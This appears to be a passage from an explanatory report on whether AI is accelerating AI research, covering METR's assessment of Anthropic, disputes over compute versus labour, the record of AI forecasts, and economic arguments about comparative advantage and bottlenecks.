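| unlimited | 5.9 | about 370 |

When AI can do half the tasks, ten times more AI labour raises output by only about a quarter. When AI labour is ten times human labour, widening the share of tasks AI can do to 90% raises output to 11, counting human labour as 1. Widening it further would not help, because 11 is the total labour available. Output reaches 68 only with both improvements. An explosion therefore needs returns above one from efficiency and capability each.

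Tadepalli estimates both from past trends. Algorithms have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year on fixed tasks, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. With returns of 1.07, each round would be only about 5% shorter than the last, so a 12-month round would be followed by rounds of 11.4 and 10.9 months, too slow for an explosion on the timescale that people worry about.

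Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22, by assuming that a model can do every research task up to its METR time horizon and none beyond it. Given how long METR's tasks take people, each doubling of the horizon would then automate about 60% of the remaining human work. This is probably too generous, since a model's success doesn't depend only on task length and METR's tasks are tidier than most research.

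In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, both returns exceeded one 49% of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the ranges only span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. None of the fifth with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

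The model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. This omission became central to the argument over the best evidence so far, which comes from inside Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a METR team examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and on 5 November it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists what Anthropic shared, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning,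 training compute, staff numbers, surveys, code counts and spending on agents. The team also interviewed about 15 people.

The main measurement, by METR, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use. The latest of these finished training in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

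The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, so that part of the recent rise is catching up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first explanation resembles nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic got its gain from reasoning a year after OpenAI. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team.

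That judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR said the speed-up might not extend to "messy" ones, Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. The team saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about these limits several times as it learned more.

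Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% estimate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the causes of the speed-up would hurt the company commercially and give others a road map for going faster.

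The hidden evidence should still carry some weight because it changed minds. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the evidence together.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, argues that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk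 Report* (2026) is milder, finding it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the early warning threshold and agreeing that catastrophic risks from them were low.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Cotra concludes that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute 0.5 a year. If compute still contributes 0.5, methods must contribute 1.5 for the total to rise from 1 to 2, so they must improve three times as fast. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace through labour alone takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra's range at this point is four to nine times, and she raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas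 faster.

The last adjustment is important. In the simplest version of Tadepalli's model, labour is the only input and each advance depends on the research done so far. Suppose research labour grows 2.4-fold a year, and AI suddenly makes everyone ten times as productive and then stops improving. Research would at first progress ten times as fast as before. The pace would fall to 2.4 times the old one after six months, 1.6 times after a year and 1.2 times after two years. The company would stay ahead of where it would have been, even as its pace fell back. AI has to keep making researchers more productive to hold progress at double speed, so we can't tell from one year of acceleration whether the loop sustains itself.

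Labour may also deserve less of the credit than METR gives it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied to METR on 28 November with a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Research compute here means the chips that run experiments, not those that train the final model. If AI makes researchers four times as productive and the number of research chips stays the same, progress speeds up by 4^0.55, or 2.1 times. Each chip also becomes worth 2.1 times as much to the company, because more ideas are waiting to be tested. If the price of chips stays constant, the company should keep adding them until research compute has also quadrupled. That multiplies progress by another 4^0.45, or 1.9, which makes it four times as fast in total.

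| | Labour | Research compute | Speed of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 |
| AI helps researchers | ×4 | ×1 | ×2.1 |
| Company adds chips to match | ×4 | ×4 | ×4 |

Labour accounts for 55% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for other causes. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out this contribution from research compute, since a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster.

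The argument's weak point is its assumption that the price of chips stays constant. The company has to take chips for experiments away from training or paying customers, or get them in a market where compute is scarce. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company adds fewer and AI's share of the credit rises. Tadepalli calculates that for AI to earn 80% of the credit it shares with compute, the price of an extra chip would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the number of chips doubled. That is a steep rise, but Anthropic has not published the figures that would show whether the price rises that fast.

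Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's account, the company buys the extra chips because AI has made them more useful, so without AI there would have been neither the labour gain nor the extra compute. METR could fairly count both as due to AI. But the distinction matters for future progress, because if Anthropic can't keep expanding research compute, the next doubling of labour will speed up software progress by 1.5 times instead of two. Tadepalli also concludes that the argument favours regulations that limit research compute.

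### Counts of code and reports by staff

The public evidence on how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers consists mostly of surveys and counts of code. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared programs as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done, though others at METR disagree.

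To illustrate the reasoning, suppose research output is proportional to code^(1/3) × other work^(2/3). Eight times as much code then doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. But Kwa's argument assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. A smaller exponent on code would shrink the gain further.

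Staff report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not translate into an equal gain for the company.

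Cotra notes that 12 is close to her estimate of ten. The match adds little support, because her estimate could easily be half or twice as large and METR gives the polls hardly any weight.

More formal surveys have had problems too. When Anthropic released an early version of Mythos, 4 of 18 people surveyed thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. With so few people, one changed answer moves the result by almost six percentage points. METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and for ignoring earlier research on how badly people judge such things. Controlled studies have found cases in which AI help slowed programmers down while they believed it sped them up.

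Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test of such claims. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings, thinking and writing, in each hour. According to the post, the company's models were very unlikely to be that useful at the time. The post predates the autumn's models, but its test would work just as well for the newer claim of a twelvefold gain.

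### What agents can do alone

Testing agents that work without human help avoids having to ask people how much they have gained. METR (2026) tried this in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The contest has some bearing on real research because Muon, a training method that developers now use widely, was invented for it.

METR measures an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve as much as the agent for the same money. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a 1% gain in speed takes a person about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which it rounded to $2,500. It then gave agents more than $10,000 to spend, starting from a record of about 86 seconds.

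The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. An agent with a $3,000 horizon improves the program as much as a person would for $3,000, which is about 1.2%, or one second of training time. With a smaller budget, the agent achieves more for the money. With $10,000, a person would improve the program by about 4%, and the agent would fall well short of that. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested their programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains, but METR thinks the contest's organisers would accept only about 70% of their changes.

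An agent that beats a person on a budget of $1,000 won't necessarily beat a person on $10,000 if it is run ten times. METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent quickly and cheaply gathers the apples on the lower branches, so a second run finds few left, while people work more slowly but can reach higher. On this view, agents speed up research by making the easy improvements, and further progress then requires either better models or people.

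The test could overstate or understate what agents can do. AI companies may have trained their models on the contest, which would make the models look more capable than they are. METR's agents also ran experiments wastefully, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, though METR doubts that a better set-up would change the horizon much. The test measures what agents do alone, not how much they help a person who directs them. Anthropic's strongest internal models are also newer than any that METR tested in July. So the result doesn't contradict the assessment of Anthropic, where staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

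### What researchers still do

Tadepalli cites one Anthropic researcher who is held up by ideas and compute but no longer by code, and another who says that people can now try ten ideas at once and see which works. This suggests that AI is taking over the engineering side of the job faster than the research side. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the engineering side as writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training runs. McCandlish summarizes the assessment as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

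Researchers also choose what to aim for. METR notes that many parts of AI research can't easily be treated as raising an existing score. In the speedrun, the goal is a shorter training time, and anyone can test a change in a couple of minutes. A company training a frontier model may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before it learns whether a new pretraining method works. Someone has to decide which methods to fund, and an agent that is good at quick, measurable improvements hasn't shown that it can make such decisions.

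Anthropic has a detailed list of the work that people still do in its model research, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli's October paper describes how the company sorted this research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers report the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their compute. Regular figures on how compute is divided would help settle the dispute between METR and Tadepalli. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of its progress.

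Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In Kwa's simple model from February 2026, listed among METR's notes, AI research reaches 99% automation around 2032.

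## How well have people predicted AI progress?

In his December 2025 essay *Horses*, Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that a machine can improve steadily for decades and still catch up with its rivals quite suddenly. According to jzhao's summary in *step changes from steady progress*, engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years. For the first 120 years this made no difference to horses, and then 90% of them disappeared within a generation. On those figures, engines became about nine times better while horses kept their work, and a further gain of only about 60% displaced them.

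Jones's other example is chess, in which computer programs gained about 50 rating points a year for 40 years. Jones wrote that a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. If machines usually overtake people this way, anyone who judges progress by whether machines beat people will notice it late.

### Checking the chess figures

Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. A player rated R who meets an opponent rated S has an expected score of

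E = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player who expects to score 90% must be 400 × log₁₀ 9, or about 382 points, ahead. A player who expects to score 10% is 382 points behind. Going from one to the other is a swing of about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year, not ten. After ten years the grandmaster would be only 118 points behind and would still score 34%.

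The real rate of improvement in chess programs seems to have been slightly lower than 50 rating points a year. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the best program a rating of about 800 in 1957, 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020. That is 43 points a year up to 2006 and 47 a year afterwards, though the 1957 figure comes from an unsourced graph.

Jones's starting point is also too late. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior played nine grandmasters in Dortmund and scored 4½ points. If grandmasters had still been winning 90% of the time, it would have scored about one. Two years later Vladimir Kramnik, one of the two world champions at the time, drew a match with another program 4–4. The strong players in the Harvard Cup, a series of contests against programs, took 84% of the points in 1989 and 65% in 1995. This puts the time when grandmasters won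 90% in the 1980s. Jones's end date is about right, since the 2006 rating and the later rate of improvement put the best program 382 points above a 2700-rated grandmaster in about 2010, a gap that corresponds to scoring about 90%. The change from grandmasters winning 90% to programs winning 90% therefore took roughly 20 years, twice as long as Jones estimated.

The general point still holds after these corrections. The table shows a machine's expected score against a rival who doesn't improve, if the machine gains 50 points a year.

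| Time | Rating gap | Machine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years before equality | −1,000 | 0.3% |
| 15 years before | −750 | 1.3% |
| 10 years before | −500 | 5% |
| 5 years before | −250 | 19% |
| Equality | 0 | 50% |
| 5 years after | +250 | 81% |
| 10 years after | +500 | 95% |

The machine improves by 250 points in every row. Its score rises by one percentage point over the first five years and by 31 percentage points over the five years before it reaches equality. jzhao warns against reading the early period of little change as a sign that the machine is far behind, because someone who has seen no change in ten years may assume that equality is still decades away.

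The table describes only one rival, though, and people differ widely in skill. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, and AI Impacts found that machines took about 49 years to cross that range. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 and lost 4–0 to a program in 1989. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace took chess, Go and backgammon as signs that general AI would need some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher.

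Grace also gave a reason why general AI might move faster. Doubling the hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, but by a very rough estimate, doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. In mathematics, at least, AI has crossed the range of human ability quickly. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. Understanding AI reported that 16 months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. How sudden the change feels depends on how fast AI improves as well as on the shape of the curve.

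### Forecasts that were too slow

Some of the clearest forecasting errors have been about AI test scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, organised a forecasting contest and reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to rise from 7% to 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. They expected 57% on the MMLU exam questions, but the best model scored 68%.

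In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on other questions, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Subject experts gave it an 8.6% chance.

AI researchers have changed their forecasts too. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, they gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* put the same question to 2,778 researchers, and their answer was 2047. A 13-year shift in one year shows that the earlier forecast didn't deserve much confidence, though it doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since neither date has arrived.

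Ajeya Cotra of METR publishes numerical forecasts and scores them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be at least 15 hours. In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote that her forecast already looked much too low and that she now expected more than 100 hours.

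Both figures are extrapolations, and they differ mainly in which past period they extend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. If horizons doubled every 196 days, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019, they would reach about 20 hours at the end of 2026. The doubling time since 2023 (131 days) gives about 40 hours, and the doubling time since 2024 (89 days) gives about 110 hours.

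Cotra also had a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards. A team can split a month-long software project into parts, and most year-long projects seem to her to be made up of tasks that take a few weeks. An agent that could reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any size, though she doubts this would work completely. Her new forecast is hard to score because METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours on the tasks it was using at the time.

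Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research followed the same trend. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (2025) gives its values for the end of 2026 as 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80%. METR's estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos, added in spring 2026, were 17.4 and 3.1 hours, so the trend's December values arrived about eight months early. (METR had changed its tasks in between, which moved some models' horizons a good deal.)

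In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt says he underestimated how well AI agents do on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. He had expected agents to complete such tasks at about four times the length they manage on METR's ordinary tasks, and now thinks the factor is about 20. An agent can write its own tests for this work and correct its mistakes until the tests pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Greenblatt also raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

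Greenblatt was also too cautious about how much AI speeds up research. In *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, April 2026), he estimated that AI made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. Engineering is only one input, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress.

By October, METR's findings at Anthropic implied that AI alone had sped up progress there about 1.7 times. The earlier estimate of 1.2 came six months before, and newer models arrived in between. Infobae reports that METR also warned that its index may exaggerate the gain, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Still, 1.2 is below the bottom of METR's range, 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group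 says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known overestimate of AI progress came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, presented this as a change that could eliminate thousands of software jobs.

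The later deadline for the forecast that AI would write 90% of code was September 2025. In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Greenblatt charitably read the forecast as a claim about Anthropic alone and concluded that it had not come true even there. By June 2026, about nine months after the deadline, Claude's reported share of the code Anthropic merged was still only "more than 80%", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged* (2026).

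Nobody has a good count of how much new code AI writes across the whole industry. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the 90% forecast a year after it was made. The blogger had expected the forecast to look laughable, but decided that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code by then.

Amodei's forecast may have been off by only a year or so for lines of code, but anyone who took it to be about programmers' output was much further off. Greenblatt points out that Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of only 20–40% from Claude in autumn 2025, when it was probably already writing most of the code they kept. Anthropic calls the eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

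In April 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a softer prediction that within a year AI would "probably" do "maybe half" the development on one project (Michigan Public, *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). The forecast is heavily hedged and leaves "development" undefined, so almost any outcome would fit it.

Anthropic made a much bolder claim in March 2025, when it told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. Working backwards from March 2027, he concluded that AI would have to be able to do virtually all research engineering by December 2026. In October, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, which is well behind that schedule. However, the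 schedule is Greenblatt's reconstruction, not Anthropic's, and he would wait until July 2027 before calling the forecast false.

The scenario *AI 2027* has overestimated the pace of AI progress in some respects and underestimated it in others. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), written by the scenario's creators, found events moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, even though coding agents had improved faster in the preceding months than they had expected. In November, thezvi judged METR's twofold speed-up to be several months ahead of the scenario.

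### Is there a pattern?

The forecasts above partly fit the common view that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its effect on the real world. Most of the forecasts that were too low were about tasks a computer can check, and most of those that were too high were about how much of people's work AI would take over. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton argued that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a forecast that belongs in the second group.

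But Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were wrong in the opposite way, too high on nearly every benchmark and too low on revenue. She made them in December 2024 for a survey by the forecasting group Sage and scored them a year later on Planned Obsolescence. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered. She expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. A bad starting figure may explain part of that miss. If revenue at the end of 2024 was really $6.4 billion, as a friend of hers calculated, her growth rate would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low.

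Revenue has since grown even faster. According to Todd, revenue at the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, early in 2026, at an eightfold annual rate. Forecasts of revenue need to be judged separately from forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy. Greenblatt guessed in April that general-purpose AI was bringing in about $100 billion a year. He multiplied this by three to allow for benefits that customers don't pay for and assumed that 65% of the effect fell in the United States, which gives about $195 billion, or 0.6% of US output. A company's sales can grow fivefold in a year while the economy barely changes, so a forecaster can be too low on revenue and too high on the wider effect.

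There are several partly true explanations for why forecasts were too low. The simplest is that people expect next year's gain to be about the same as last year's. This could explain the 2021 forecasts, which predicted a gain of six points on MATH when the actual gain was 43. It can't explain Cotra's, because she started from an exponential trend and was still too low once that trend steepened.

The way test scores rise probably matters more. Steady improvement in AI hardly moves a benchmark score at first, then moves it very fast. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 24%, and on the logistic curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, a second improvement of the same size would take them to 83%, leaving little room for further gains. A forecaster who extends a straight line from the bottom of the curve will guess too low, and one who extends it from the middle will guess too high, even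 if both are right about how fast AI is improving.

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that nobody can forecast the scores of models a few years from now, because the tests that would challenge those models don't exist yet.

People also tend to predict more from high test scores than the tests support. By 2018 language models had passed human performance on a reading comprehension test, but Second Thoughts points out that they were still useless for most tasks. People could make the same mistake with Amodei's forecast, which is about lines of code rather than test scores. Even users can misjudge how much AI helps them. Programmers in controlled studies, for example, have misjudged their own speed.

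The forecasts people remember are a biased sample. Someone who notes down a chief executive's boast to laugh at it a year later is choosing a prediction likely to fail, and the people who repeat embarrassing underestimates usually expect fast progress. Executives also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Cotra's scores are better evidence than either kind of selection because she wrote down all her answers beforehand, but they cover one person's answers for one year. There is weak support for the general rule about benchmarks and the economy, and somewhat more for the narrower finding that forecasters have underestimated AI on work it can check for itself.

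### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts of advanced AI are more than 20 years apart, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median, assuming it happens this century) |
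| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047 (median, same assumption) |
| Greenblatt | April 2026 | a leading AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than go back to the AI of 2020 | early 2031 (median) |
| Cotra | spring 2026 | roughly the same | early 2030 (median) |
| AI Futures Project | early 2026 | AI that fully automates coding | 2028, if events keep to 65% of the pace of *AI 2027* |
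| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | within two to three years |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI", able to do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |

The panel's figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its milestone is the most demanding in the table, because a single occupation in which good professionals still beat AI would delay it. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. A similar group gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3% chance, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates are too late, though a poor forecast about a mathematics contest isn't strong evidence about every office job.

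Hassabis's forecast appears in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026) and Legg's in Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Both men helped to found DeepMind and see unreleased models, so they know more than outsiders but also have more to gain from optimism. Hassabis has at least proposed a demanding test, which is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an AI researcher, which The Indian Express mentions, is a company target and therefore weak evidence of how likely it is.

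Anthropic compared its staff with the public in *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026). Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. When Anthropic polled them in August, the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but they differed on how fast they expected it to improve. Jones thinks people get this kind of judgement wrong when they look only at results.

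Forecasters' opinions moved in both directions during 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) covers soaring revenue, METR's graph and a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also AI's continued trouble running a business. In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but progress in February persuaded her that it was about right. If the year ends without such automation, as now seems nearly certain, that will hardly show whether 10% was too high, because she gave that outcome a 90% chance. Greenblatt gives his dates to a fraction of a year but admits that they moved noticeably later in a single week, just from thinking about them more.

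## Why might people keep a role as machines improve, and why might they not?

Most forecasts of advanced AI give a date by which machines could do people's work. Economists have several reasons to think many people would keep doing that work even then, but only some of these reasons would still hold once AI could do everything a person can.

### Comparative advantage

People can have paid work even if machines do everything better. This idea comes from the economist David Ricardo's theory of trade, in which a country gains by concentrating on the goods it can make while giving up the least other output. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this to AI, which is limited by compute as people are limited by time. A chip that is busy with one task can't do another.

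Suppose a software company has 10 hours of AI time and 20 hours of human time a day. In an hour, AI can write 20 pieces of code or 5 test reports, and a person can write one piece of code or one report. The company needs 40 reports a day and wants as much code as possible.

| What people do | Machine-hours on reports | Machine-hours on code | Pieces of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 40 |
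| Write code | 8 | 2 | 60 |
| Write reports | 4 | 6 | 120 |

If AI is five times as fast as a person at writing reports but 20 times as fast at writing code, a company does best when people write the reports and AI writes the code.

The example also limits what people can earn. An hour of a person's reports saves a fifth of a machine-hour. If machine time costs $50 an hour, the company will pay at most $10, because above that it would be cheaper to buy more machine time. In general,

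highest wage = price of a machine-hour × machine-hours needed to replace an hour of the person's work

If AI became ten times as fast at reports, the limit would fall to $1, unless the price of machine time rose, which it might well do. If companies had uses for AI worth $1,000 a machine-hour, the limit at the old speed would be $200. People could therefore earn good wages even if machines were better at the work, though Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* stresses that the argument claims only that this is possible.

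Critics object that the principle of comparative advantage guarantees very little. The essay *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out that it does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which we still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car. Horses could still do useful work, but for most of them that work was no longer worth the cost of feed.

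Growth in compute also weakens the protection. If the company's machine time grew tenfold and it still wanted three pieces of code for every report, it would need about 297 reports a day. People would write 20 of them, or 7% instead of half. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) explains that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. A large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price, as does AI with plenty of compute. People could still sell reports, but only at the price of the machine time they save.

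*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that the principle can also fail when work passes through a series of steps. Suppose AI finds a software fault, a person writes the repair in 10 minutes, and AI tests it, with people having the advantage only at writing the repair. If the person also needs 20 minutes to read what the AI found and explain the repair, the company may prefer to let AI do all three steps, even if its repairs are slightly worse.

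### When one slow step holds up the rest

A second reason to expect work for people is that AI may speed up only part of a job. If a job takes ten hours and AI makes eight of them instant, a person can do five jobs in the time that one used to take, but no more, however fast the AI becomes. The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − s), where s is the share of the time that AI eliminates. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

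*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites a review of studies in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. If the rest of their work took as long as before, instant and perfect code would multiply a developer's output by 1.1 to 2.6.

The remaining steps also become more valuable. Before AI, saving one of the ten hours raised output by 11%. With AI, only two hours are left, and saving one doubles output. In the lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) accordingly treats bottlenecks as a source of demand for labour.

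The economist Michael Kremer described a version of this in 1993 in which quality matters as well as speed. Kremer named it the O-ring theory after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In its simplest form, the value of a product with n steps is

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the quality of one step. If every step is 99% right, ten steps give 0.90, and if every step is 95% right, they give 0.60. One bad step spoils the good ones, so it pays to put a careful person on whatever step the machine does worst.

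Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's function to AI, and Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through their model step by step. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and a task that gets t hours reaches quality a·t. If a company automates k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the others, and output becomes

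Y = θ^k × (a·h/(n − k))^(n − k)

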